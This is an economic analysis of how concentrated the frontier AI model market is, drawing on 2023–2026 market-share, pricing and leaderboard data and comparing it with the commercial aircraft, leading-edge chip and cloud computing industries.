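An investor with shares in two rivals gains less when one takes customers from the other. Google, for example, owns all of DeepMind, while its contract normally limits it to 14.99% of Anthropic. If Gemini takes a customer worth $100 in profit from Claude, Google gains $100 and loses at most about $15 through its Anthropic shares. It may also lose the rent on the chips that Anthropic would have used. Google therefore has slightly less reason to take customers from Anthropic than from OpenAI. It still has plenty of reason to compete, and Anthropic has no matching reason to hold back from competing with Google.

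Amazon and Microsoft have more to gain if OpenAI and Anthropic avoid a price war, because higher prices at both labs would raise the value of their investments. But they also rent computing to the labs, and a price war that led customers to use much more AI would increase those sales. For Amazon, the investment probably matters more at present. A 10% fall in the value of its Anthropic holding would cost it about $24 billion, while Anthropic's minimum spending with Amazon averages $11 billion a year.

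Amazon has limited power to act on that interest. Anthropic gives its strategic partners shares without ordinary voting rights. Its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board. Amazon's contract also caps its stake at 12%, though the value of the loans it cannot convert into shares still rises and falls with Anthropic's. Amazon would therefore have to influence Anthropic through computing supplies, prices or further funding.

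Some financial investors also hold stakes in more than one lab. Fortune (2026) lists Sequoia among Anthropic's backers, and Sequoia had already invested in OpenAI and xAI. Shared investors have not prevented price competition so far. Price cuts and discounts slowed Anthropic's revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026.

Shared suppliers may matter more because of what they learn about the labs. In internal documents obtained by the FTC, one cloud company described its partnership as a "crystal ball" into future computing needs. A company that supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic can see part of each lab's expansion plans long before its rivals can. Unless the contracts keep that information separate, the supplier could use it to plan its own models or to decide how much capacity to offer each lab.

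## Market shares, technical leads and entry since 2023

In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market in which OpenAI had most of the customers and its GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. When they revised their paper in November 2024, sixteen labs had models that users rated above the original GPT-4. The barrier to entry seems to have collapsed in little more than a year.

But GPT-4 was a fixed target, and the best models had improved since its release. The ratings came from LMSYS (now LM Arena), the public ranking that converts user votes into scores. A model rated D points above another should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their comparisons. The original GPT-4 scored 1186 and OpenAI's best model scored 1340, so a model that had only just passed GPT-4 would have lost about 71% of its comparisons with OpenAI's best.

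At the rate estimated earlier, the cost of matching GPT-4 had also dropped about 13-fold in 20 months. Only four labs (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic) were within 54 points of the top. The sixteen labs can follow the frontier, but four is a better count of those that had reached it.

### What businesses pay for

The longest record of business customers comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Willison (2024) quotes its figures for 2023 and 2024, and Menlo Ventures (2025) covers the middle of 2025. The two latest rows come from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) and measure spending on APIs, the connections through which a company's own software uses a model.

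| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 50% | 12% | Not given | Enterprise market share |
| 2024 | 34% | 24% | Not given | Enterprise market share |
| Mid-2025 | 25% | 32% | 20% | Use in working products |
| 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% | API spending |
| 2026 | 31% | 55% | 9% | API spending |

The measures differ, so small changes between rows mean little, but those differences are unlikely to explain the large changes. OpenAI lost half its share in less than two years, and Anthropic rose from far behind the leader to more than half the market.

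a16z's *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race* put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models at about 56%, while Menlo Ventures put it at 27% at roughly the same time. According to The Decoder, a16z is an investor in OpenAI, and it surveyed 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in revenue. They expected Anthropic to receive only 18% of their spending in 2026. For its 2025 report, Menlo surveyed about 500 American decision-makers and combined their answers with its own model of the market. Each firm ranked a company it had invested in first. Some of the gap may come from the choice of customers, since a16z surveyed only very large companies and young software firms may buy differently.

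Ramp handles card and bill payments for more than 85,000 American businesses and counts how many pay each AI company, so its figures don't depend on asking people what they use. Less than 1% of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic in mid-2023, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). Anthropic passed OpenAI in April 2026, with 34.4% against 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). By October, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, as Ramp's economist Kharazian (2026) reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

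Ramp's customers are not a random sample of businesses, and the records miss free tools and personal accounts. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) contrasts Ramp's September figure, in which 55.9% of businesses paid for some AI product, with a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI.

Many businesses buy from both leaders. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian found that 16% paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8% a year before. The October figures imply a much larger overlap. Only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, but the shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% must have paid both, which is half of all businesses paying for AI. This fits what OpenAI's customers told Gil in 2023 about wanting a second supplier, and it means many customers can move spending between the two labs without opening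 a new account.

### Calculating concentration

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score (Akimitsu, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

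Ramp also tracks spending on tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Its figures for the week ending October 23, 2026 give this result:

| Seller | Share of token spending | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60.5% | 3,660 |
| OpenAI | 35.1% | 1,232 |
| SpaceXAI | 2.2% | 5 |
| Google | 1.9% | 4 |
| Cursor | 0.1% | 0 |
| Total | 99.8% | 4,901 |

A score of 4,901 is about what a market split equally between two firms would have. Menlo's API figures are equivalent to about two and a half equal firms in 2026, down from about three and a half in 2025. On both measures, business spending is more concentrated than you would expect from a forecast of three to five labs. But Google, Meta and SpaceXAI's parent have other sources of money, so they can stay at the frontier without winning much of this market.

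A single week's shares are unreliable. Four weeks earlier, Anthropic had 51.3% and OpenAI 44.2%. Total token spending grew 8.9% in between, so the shares imply that spending rose 28% at Anthropic and fell 14% at OpenAI. But Kharazian's figures for all of October show that it grew only 0.5% at Anthropic and 2.1% at OpenAI. Ramp warns that its token data covers only businesses that use its product for managing AI spending. Kharazian also found that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the two labs' revenue, so a few customers can shift the shares a great deal.

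### What developers and consumers use

Among developers who use OpenRouter, however, Chinese models led. The service, which gives developers access to many companies' models, handled 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22, 2026. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion of those tokens. The three American models in the top nine processed 19 trillion. DeepSeek's two most popular models accounted for 38% of all traffic.

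OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* states that its data covers only traffic through OpenRouter and measures tokens, not spending. Two of the ten most-used models in early September were free versions. A company that has settled on Claude or GPT can buy directly from the lab, so OpenRouter's users probably include a disproportionate number of developers comparing prices.

Menlo Ventures found a similar split between use and money. Open-weight models had 19% of business usage in 2026 but only 4% of spending, so businesses spent less than a fifth as much on them as on other models for the same amount of use. Usage measures therefore include many companies that earn very little. Akimitsu's index for model usage is near 1,150, equivalent to almost nine equal-sized firms, while token spending in Ramp's sample is equivalent to two.

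Usage may have become more concentrated since Akimitsu wrote in August, although Akimitsu may have used different data. DeepSeek's 38% share alone would add about 1,470 points to the index. A leading position for DeepSeek would also fit poorly with the usual forecast, which rarely includes Chinese companies.

The evidence on consumers is older and rougher. In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra found that OpenAI had a large lead in users even though its rivals had nearly caught up technically. Chow used the number of app-store reviews as a stand-in for market share in 2025 and also found OpenAI ahead. Reviews accumulate over an app's lifetime, so this method favours the oldest popular app. It also misses people who use a chatbot on the web or inside another product.

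Chow expected consumers to behave as they do with search engines. People rarely put the same question to five search engines, and he counted only two companies that had ever dominated search, Yahoo and then Google. If he is right, one firm could dominate the consumer market while businesses keep splitting their spending between two or three. A lab could then keep its position because its product is familiar, even if a rival had a better model.

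### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its lead lasted about a year. Anthropic briefly took first place on the LMSYS leaderboard in March 2024. Google DeepMind took it in early August, and OpenAI regained it by November. Korinek and Vipra noticed that OpenAI repeatedly released an update soon after losing the top position. In November 2024, the best model from each of the four leading labs was less than three months old.

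Leads were still short in late 2026. On October 28, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, when only selected users had access to it. Three weeks later, the firm ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Google's next release, Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis and LMSYS use different methods, so their scores are not comparable, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the same three labs that took turns in first place in 2024.

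Public rankings can also understate a lab's lead, because they leave out models that the lab has not yet released or uses only internally.

Customers respond quickly to a new release. For much of October, Google received between 20% and 30% of OpenRouter users' combined spending on Google and Anthropic models. On November 29, eleven days after Gemini 4 Neon came out, it received 51.5%, according to Radar Digital's *Google surpasses Anthropic on OpenRouter for the first time in 2026* (2026). That was one day on one service, but it is evidence against strong loyalty among developers.

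### A crowded leaderboard

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, followed 422 models from 59 organisations on LM Arena from March 2024 to September 2026. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the best model and the tenth-best shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth shrank by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold, so the narrowing was not only due to the same labs releasing more models. A model 100 points behind loses to the leader about 64% of the time.

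Raman and colleagues then studied 106 cases in which one of 12 developers replaced its best model, comparing the results in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. For every extra 10 points by which the old model had trailed the best rival in a category, the new one gained about 4.8 points more. Random errors in the ratings can produce a false pattern of this kind, since an unluckily low score tends to be followed by a higher one. The researchers corrected for this and the result barely changed.

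In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer stayed relatively strong or relatively weak in every quarter. This partly supports Amodei's claim that the leading models are good at different things. But the differences have been shrinking after an initial increase, and OpenAI and Anthropic have similar profiles, with both doing relatively well at following instructions and handling long requests. If users care about the same categories, the two labs that dominate business spending are among each other's closest substitutes.

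Raman and colleagues found that the effective number of developers on OpenRouter, calculated with the same conversion from the concentration index to equal-sized firms, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This rise in usage diversity is evidence against a market closing around a few firms, but Menlo's figures for business spending moved toward greater concentration over roughly the same period.

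One possible reason is that leaderboard votes don't reflect differences that businesses will pay for. Users judge answers to their own requests, many of which several models can now handle well. Businesses spend most on coding agents, which may work through a long series of steps before anyone checks the result, so a difference in reliability that barely shows in single answers can matter a great deal. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time; at 98% per step, it succeeds only 13% of the time.

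The researchers did not claim that competition on leaderboards caused the convergence, and they warned that differences in the categories may not matter much to users. Their evidence best supports the narrower claim that many developers can now get close to the leader on this kind of test.

### How far behind the challengers are

In November 2024, the best-known open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1, was 73 points behind OpenAI's best model and would have lost about 60% of comparisons between the two. Several Chinese labs were also close. Today, the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the American frontier by some months.

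A lag of months is enough for a lab to lose most of the high-paying customers. Only 0.3% of Ramp's businesses paid DeepSeek in September 2026. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* concluded that Chinese models had not visibly reduced adoption of OpenAI or Anthropic, although many businesses cared about price. Ramp could easily miss some use of DeepSeek, because a company can download DeepSeek's model and run it on rented chips without paying DeepSeek. By Menlo's count, open-weight models' share of business usage rose from 11% to 19% in a year.

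Chinese labs also face US chip restrictions, a barrier separate from fixed costs and customer demand. They had been using Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, so they did not have to import them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access completely.

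Less frequent releases would widen the gap even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose a lab releases a model every six months, and each is six months behind the frontier at release. Just before the next release, the lab's latest model is a year behind, so the lab's average lag is nine months. If the lab releases only once a year, the average lag is a year and the maximum is 18 months. Each new model might also start further behind, because the lab would have less computing power for training.

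The rule therefore helps keep the number of frontier labs small, but a government can change it, and Chinese companies have a strong reason to develop their own chips. The rule also does not affect models people have already downloaded.

### Who entered, left and came back

| Company | Change since 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection, Adept and Character | Gave up building frontier models in 2024 | Out of the race |
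| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Founded in March 2023 and in the top three on LMSYS 17 months later | 6.3% of Ramp's businesses pay it, up from 4.1% a month earlier |
| Google | Fell behind when chatbots took off, then led LMSYS in August 2024 | Competes for first place, with a small share of business spending |
| Meta | Gave away Llama and reached 9% of business usage by mid-2025 | Still one of Epoch AI's five labs, but not a leading seller in Ramp's data |
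| Mistral | Entered in 2023 | 0.2% of Ramp's businesses paid it in September |
| Amazon | Funded Anthropic while building its own models | Sells a low-cost open-weight model, Ergo |

xAI is the clearest successful entry. Korinek and Vipra took its rise as proof that anyone willing to spend enough could challenge the leaders. Few companies can spend on that scale, and xAI also had Elon Musk's backing and a close relationship with the social network X. The amount needed has grown enormously since then. SpaceXAI's recent growth among businesses is fast but starts from a very low base.

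Newer challengers have mostly entered below the frontier with open-weight models. In October 2026, Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, according to The Next Web. Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, The Rundown AI reported. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two other coding tests.

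Many of these companies do not need to make money from their models. Amazon can earn revenue from the computing that people use to run Ergo. Nvidia sells chips, and a free version of its Nemotron 3 Ultra was among OpenRouter's ten most-used models in September. Korinek and Vipra gave a similar explanation for Llama. Meta earned its money from advertising, and its first model was not good enough to sell against the leaders, so giving it away cost little. Companies like these can keep entering even if selling models is unprofitable, which puts downward pressure on the prices of models just behind the frontier.

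Gil's 2025 distinction between seven core companies and three or four clear winners has held up well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are still competing for first place, with SpaceXAI a possible fourth. Microsoft and Mistral, also among the seven, are not near the top of the rankings or spending figures. No lab in the leading group has dropped out since 2024, though investors have been very generous throughout.

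### Prices

Gemini 4 Neon has a list price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to Radar Digital. Artificial Analysis found that Neon performed about as well as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding agent, at roughly half the cost per task.

Customers pay much less than this on average. In the week ending October 23, businesses in Ramp's sample paid OpenAI and Anthropic an average of $0.56 per million tokens. They probably use cheaper models for much of their work, and labs often give discounts for large orders and for text that a model has already processed. List prices are therefore a poor guide to what a lab earns.

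The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen fastest. OpenAI cut its price per unit of output by 92% in the 20 months after GPT-4's release, while its models got better. The price of output as good as the original GPT-4's must therefore have fallen by at least as much, or about 78% a year. Customers whose tasks an older model can handle benefit from this decline, but those who always want the best model may save much less.

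OpenAI's average price fell 42% over the four weeks to October 23, from $0.80 to $0.46 per million tokens, while Anthropic's fell 16%, from $0.73 to $0.61. OpenAI had been the more expensive of the two and is now the cheaper. This looks more like undercutting than matching, although parallel price changes alone cannot show whether firms are competing or holding back.

Average prices also fall when customers switch to cheaper models, so the labs may not have cut their list prices by this much. But switching probably does not explain the whole decline, because Kharazian found that the most advanced models' share of spending rose slightly in October, from 67.7% to 69.5%, and Anthropic reported price cuts in the third quarter. Kharazian expects SpaceXAI to push prices down further.

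Across all the models in Ramp's token data, customers bought 37% more tokens over the four weeks and spent 9% more, so the average price fell 21%. If the lower price caused all of the extra use, a 1% price cut raised demand by about 1.4%. Cournot's formula would then give three labs with identical models a gross margin of about 24%, far below the 67% in Amodei's example. But AI use was growing anyway, so demand may be less sensitive to price than this, which would make the labs' margins safer.

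## Comparison with commercial aircraft and advanced chips

Frontier labs have more in common with planemakers than with airlines. Like the labs, planemakers spend heavily on development and then sell to companies that compete with one another. Two companies, Boeing and Airbus, build almost all large jets, while hundreds of airlines fly similar planes on overlapping routes. Arguments about AI profits often use commercial aviation as a warning. Narayanan and Kapur cite its typical net margins of 2% to 4%, which are often too low to repay investors for their capital, but these are the margins of airlines.

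Having only one serious rival doesn't guarantee a planemaker a good return. Boeing lost money every year from 2019 to 2024, while Airbus kept about 6% of its 2024 revenue as profit.

### Why the market holds so few planemakers

Boeing spent almost eight years and more than $15 billion on its 787 before it sold one, according to ITIF (2018), a technology think tank that opposes adding more competitors to the industry. Baldwin and Krugman (1988), in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft*, put the life of a successful design at about 20 years. A planemaker therefore launches few new designs, and each one puts the company's survival at risk.

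The cost of building each plane falls as workers gain experience. Baldwin and Krugman used an industry estimate that each doubling of total past production cuts the cost of the next plane by about 13%. The development cost per plane also falls as sales rise. The economists assumed a development cost of $1.5 billion for a medium-range wide-body, or $15 million per plane if the maker sells 100 and $3 million if it sells 500. Such a plane sold for about $50 million in 1984. Baldwin and Krugman concluded that the world market never supported more than two makers of closely competing planes, and perhaps only one without government help.

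Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas tested that limit in the early 1970s with two very similar three-engine jets, the L-1011 TriStar and the DC-10, and both companies lost heavily. *A Dynamic Analysis of the Market for Wide-Bodied Commercial Aircraft* (Benkard, 2004) estimated that the first ten TriStars cost about $220 million each to build, in 1994 dollars, when the plane sold for around $60 million. Costs fell, but the price stayed below the average cost of production for essentially all of the TriStar's 14 years. Lockheed lost about $2.5 billion on production, on top of the $2.5 billion it had spent on development, for a total of roughly $20 million for each of some 250 planes. It then stopped making civil aircraft.

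Benkard found that Lockheed had good reasons to carry on for so long. Every sale made later planes cheaper to build, and the company always had a reasonable chance of profits, though they never came. Pausing would also have raised its costs. Benkard estimated that a planemaker loses about 40% of its accumulated experience each year as workers leave or get out of practice. Doubling experience cuts the labour per plane by 36%, and on these estimates a year without production would raise it by about as much.

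Benkard built a model of the industry that included these forces, without fitting it to data on profit margins. The model predicted that the TriStar's launch price would be 49% of its production cost, and the actual figure was 48%. It also predicted Lockheed's exit to within a year. Investors could likewise be acting rationally in funding several AI labs that lose money for a decade, even if the market has room for only some of them.

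### How governments created the second planemaker

In July 1967, France, Britain and Germany launched a project to build a European wide-body jet at an expected cost of $532 million. No private investors were ready to finance a direct competitor to Boeing, according to American Compass' *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing*. The three governments agreed to pay the whole development cost, as Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off* describes. Airbus delivered its first A300 in 1974 but did not sell many planes until 1979. It had to repay its government loans, known as launch aid, only to the extent that it made a profit, so the governments carried much of the risk that shareholders normally would.

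Baldwin and Krugman simulated the contest between the A300 and Boeing's 767. They assumed Cournot competition, the same model that Amodei applied to AI labs, because airlines negotiate each order separately and list prices mean little. They estimated the subsidy to Airbus at about $1.5 billion in 1974 dollars, far below the $10–12 billion that Boeing sometimes suggested. Without Airbus, Boeing would have charged about 40% more for the 767. In the version of the simulation they found more realistic, competition from Airbus cut the 767's value to Boeing from $6.3 billion to $1.0 billion. Europe roughly broke even, the United States lost, and airlines and passengers elsewhere gained.

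These figures are rough. Baldwin and Krugman fitted their model to a single year's data, and Benkard noted that earlier models of this kind had failed to reproduce actual prices. In a published comment on the paper, the economist Richard Harris wrote that Boeing's military work may also have amounted to a subsidy. But whatever the exact numbers, the market for medium-range wide-bodies had two sellers because governments were willing to wait more than a decade for results.

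Subsidies also affected prices after both firms were established. The United States and Europe agreed to limit these subsidies in 1992, and Irwin and Pavcnik's *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited* estimates that aircraft prices then rose by about 3.7%.

### The 1997 merger

McDonnell Douglas's share of the industry's unfilled orders, measured by value, fell from around 19% in 1988 to 6% in 1996. Boeing had 64%, and buying McDonnell Douglas would raise its share to 70%, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 30 July 1997* (1997).

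American regulators let the merger go ahead. The FTC found that McDonnell Douglas had for decades invested much less than its rivals in new planes and factories, and that most airlines would no longer consider buying from it. Sutton's theory of endogenous sunk costs predicts that a firm will lose customers if it stops matching its rivals' spending on quality. One FTC commissioner wanted to pursue the case further, and noted that the company's civil aircraft business had still won 4% of orders in 1996 and had a $7 billion backlog.

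Even a weak third competitor had lowered prices. A study for Airbus of 52 sales contests between 1994 and 1996 found that Airbus had to cut prices by more than 7% of the list price when McDonnell Douglas took part. Airbus had an interest in that result, but airlines gave the European Commission similar evidence. Of 20 airlines that had considered McDonnell Douglas before choosing a rival, 13 said its presence had helped them get a better price or terms. Google's 1.9% share of token spending in Ramp's sample may similarly understate how much Google limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge.

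Benkard simulated a rule against large market shares and found that it would very probably hurt airlines, presumably because each maker would build fewer planes and learn less from building them. Benkard also found that a monopolist facing no threat of new entrants would do serious harm, so the findings don't support letting Boeing and Airbus merge.

The Commission worried most about contracts that locked customers in. American, Delta and Continental had each agreed to buy only from Boeing for about 20 years. These deals together covered an estimated 13% of the worldwide orders still open to competition over that period. Boeing agreed to end exclusive deals as a condition of European approval, according to FlightGlobal.

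### China's attempt to become the third

The Chinese state-owned company COMAC delivered its first C919, a competitor to the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737, in December 2022. It had delivered 43 by the end of September 2026, 11 of them in the first nine months of 2026 (Global Times, *C919’s average daily flights per aircraft approaching Airbus A320’s level*, 2026). Airbus delivered 547 aircraft in the same nine months (Comoglio, *Airbus Needs 323 Q4 Deliveries to Hit 870 Aircraft Target*, 2026), a rate of 11 in less than six days.

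COMAC's deliveries fell 35% in 2026 as trade tensions with the United States restricted its access to Western engines and electronics, according to CAPA's *What’s behind COMAC’s slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?*. ch-aviation's *US caps aircraft parts exports to COMAC* reports that the US Commerce Department has begun limiting how many aircraft parts it licenses for export to the company. US rules on advanced chips are a similar obstacle for Chinese AI labs.

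COMAC also needs foreign regulators' approval before it can sell widely abroad. *EU test pilots find ‘no major hardware risks’ with China’s C919 jet* (Chen, 2026) reported that European pilots were finishing their test flights in July 2026, but that it was unclear when Europe would certify the C919. The plane made its first international flight the following month, according to Euronews' *Can China’s C919 jet take on Boeing and Airbus?* (2026). China has some leverage because its airlines are important Airbus customers. NBR's *Delayed Airbus deliveries tied to Comac C919 approval* (2026) linked delays in Airbus deliveries in China to Europe's slow progress on the C919.

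### The 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its single-aisle jet with more fuel-efficient engines. Boeing was considering an entirely new plane, which would have taken much longer to develop. In July 2011, American Airlines ordered 260 jets from Airbus and 200 from Boeing, including 100 of a re-engined 737 that Boeing had not yet launched. An exclusive deal that Boeing gave up in 1997 would have committed American to buying only Boeing planes until 2018. Boeing's board approved the re-engined plane, later named the 737 MAX, in August 2011.

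The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. False readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

Indonesian investigators blamed the Lion Air crash on a combination of causes, including the reliance on one sensor, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, missing information in the manuals and poor maintenance. In its final report in September 2020, the US House transportation committee linked Boeing's decisions to the pressure of competing with the A320neo. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its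 pilots needed it. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault and judged the outcome catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing had not told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, about this result.

The FAA certified the MAX as a modification of a design it had first approved in 1967, and left many of the checks to Boeing employees. An international panel of regulators found that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to assess it independently. The rules also gave Boeing a reason to keep modifying an old design, because certifying a modified plane is easier than certifying a new one. But regulators grounded the whole fleet, which no customer could have done, and the FAA did not let the MAX fly again for 20 months, until Boeing had redesigned the software.

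Having only one rival probably added to the pressure on Boeing, since an airline that bought the A320neo might stay with Airbus for decades. It also limited the business Boeing lost after the crashes, because Airbus had already sold its single-aisle production for years ahead and could not take most of Boeing's customers. Boeing still had roughly $20 billion in direct costs from the crisis.

But the market had not been safer when it had more planemakers. In 1974, when Lockheed, McDonnell Douglas and Boeing were all selling wide-body jets, a DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris and crashed, also killing 346 people. McDonnell Douglas and the FAA had known the door was weak since an accident in 1972, but the FAA had relied on voluntary repairs. In both cases, the planemaker was racing a close competitor and the regulator failed to insist on a fix in time. The number of firms seems to have mattered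 less than whether someone outside them understood the danger and was willing to act.

### How chipmaking came close to one leader

The cost of a leading chip factory rose from about $4 million in the late 1960s to around $20 billion today, according to tmychow. At that rate, the cost doubled every four to five years. Frontier AI training costs double in less than ten months, even on the lowest estimate of their growth.

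Chow counted 26 companies making chips at 130 nanometres in the early 2000s and three at 7 nanometres in 2020. These labels once described the size of a chip's features but now mainly mark successive generations of manufacturing. The three companies in 2020 were Taiwan's TSMC, South Korea's Samsung and America's Intel, which called its comparable process 10 nanometres at the time. GlobalFoundries had abandoned its 7-nanometre plans in 2018. China's SMIC later made similar chips with older equipment, so a count today would give four.

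The figure of 26 is less exact. Chow called all 26 companies foundries, which make chips for others, but far fewer foundries than that were working at 130 nanometres. The total makes sense only if it includes companies such as Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, which mainly made their own chips, and it depends on whose processes counted as 130 nanometres. "About 26 manufacturers" would be more accurate, though the number clearly fell steeply.

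Chow also wrote that only TSMC remained at the frontier, with around 67% of the market. That figure matches industry estimates of TSMC's share of foundry revenue in late 2024, but it includes older chips and excludes the chips Intel makes for itself. TSMC's share of the most advanced chips is usually put at about 90%. However, Samsung and Intel were also making 2-nanometre-class chips by the end of 2025, so the frontier had three producers, although TSMC had the large majority of sales.

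TSMC's size reinforces its lead. Its factories process more wafers than its rivals' do, so its engineers find and correct defects sooner. A chip designer with an expensive product has little reason to choose a factory that produces more faulty chips. TSMC earned a gross margin of 56% in 2024, while Intel's manufacturing business lost about $13 billion. In 2025, the US government took a stake of roughly 10% in Intel. Narayanan and Kapur treat TSMC as an exception to the rule that builders of expensive infrastructure earn little, and attribute its success to its near-monopoly.

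The leader also changed as the number of producers fell. Intel had the best manufacturing for decades, then ran into long delays and lost its lead to TSMC in the late 2010s.

### What carries over to AI

| | Large jets | Leading-edge chips | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product life | About 20 years | Two or three years at the frontier, with many more years of sales | Often only weeks or months at the frontier |
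| Speed of imitation | Decades | Several years | Months |
| Cost of switching supplier | High, because of pilot training and spare parts | High, because customers must redesign their chips | Low for model access, higher for products built on it |
| Certification | Governments must approve each design | Customers do their own testing | No general US requirement for approval before release |
| State support | Launch aid and military contracts | Subsidies, public investment and export controls | Mostly private finance, with export controls that hold back Chinese labs |
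| Growth in demand | About 5% a year, as forecast in 1997 | About 2.5-fold a year in computing power for AI chips | 47% in one quarter at Anthropic |

Frontier AI labs most resemble aircraft and chip makers in that they must spend enormous sums before they know what they will sell, and competition forces them to keep spending. In both older industries this left three or fewer producers at the frontier, which supports the claim that there will be few labs but also suggests that five is a lot. McDonnell Douglas and GlobalFoundries stayed in business for years after their rivals had moved ahead, so an early count of companies would have overestimated how many could last.

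The comparison fails in two ways because AI models have much shorter product lives than aircraft. Boeing can spread its spending on a design over two decades of sales, while a lab has to recover much of the cost of a model within months. But a lab also gets another chance much sooner. Lockheed's airliner business never recovered from the TriStar, whereas Google was back in first place less than two years after falling behind. Short product lives make it easier for a lab both to lose first place and to regain it, so they don't clearly favour either old or new members of the leading group.

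Imitation is a bigger problem for the forecast. A planemaker's experience stays largely within its own workforce, and COMAC is still far behind after years of state support. AI methods spread much faster. As Chow pointed out, this is partly because California, where many of the labs are based, does not enforce noncompete agreements. Unlike the leading labs, Boeing and Airbus have no close followers to hold down their prices.

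Switching costs also protect planemakers. The European Commission found that airlines save so much by keeping one type of aircraft that they may buy it even when a competing plane is cheaper. Many businesses, by contrast, already pay both OpenAI and Anthropic. The labs' position could become more like the planemakers' if AI agents lock customers in, or if certification becomes compulsory, because large labs can bear the cost of certification more easily than small ones.

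Demand for AI is growing far faster than demand for air travel ever did. A market growing 5% a year needs about 31 years to grow by the same factor as Anthropic's revenue would in one year at its third-quarter pace. This faster growth could leave room for more AI labs than there are planemakers, unless costs grow just as fast.

In both industries, the producers behind the leader often needed someone to cover years of losses. European governments covered Airbus's losses, and Intel's other businesses and the US government have covered those of Intel's factories. Cloud companies and other investors have funded AI labs' losses generously, but Europe waited 12 years for Airbus to sell planes in large numbers, and private investors may not be that patient with a lab that falls behind.

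## Comparison with cloud computing

Google's cloud business had an owner willing to wait years for profits. The business lost $5.6 billion in 2020 and made its first quarterly profit in early 2023, about 15 years after Google began selling cloud services. In the third quarter of 2026, it earned $11.1 billion in operating profit on revenue of $30.7 billion, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*.

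Gil and Amodei both modeled their forecasts on cloud computing. Amodei told Patel that monopolies like Facebook usually come from network effects, where each new user makes the product more useful to the others, whereas the cloud industry has few companies because it is so expensive to enter.

### Eleven years of market shares

Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimates how businesses divide their spending on cloud infrastructure.

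| Period | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 31% | 9% | 4% | 7% |
| Second quarter of 2017 | 34% | 11% | 5% | 8% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 29% | 20% | 13% | Not given |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% | About 1% |

The 2015 figures come from Synergy Research Group's *AWS Remains Dominant Despite Microsoft and Google Growth Surges* (2016), and the trade magazine Mission Critical published the 2017 figures. The recent figures appear in Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) and Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026).

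The number of large cloud providers has been very stable, though their membership has been somewhat less so. Amazon has led throughout, and the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google has risen from 44% to 61%. IBM was the third-largest provider in late 2017, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Keeps Growing at Over 40%; Amazon Still Increases its Share* (2017), but has since almost disappeared from the rankings. Google has quadrupled its share, and it will move into second place within a year if it and Microsoft both repeat the past year's change in share.

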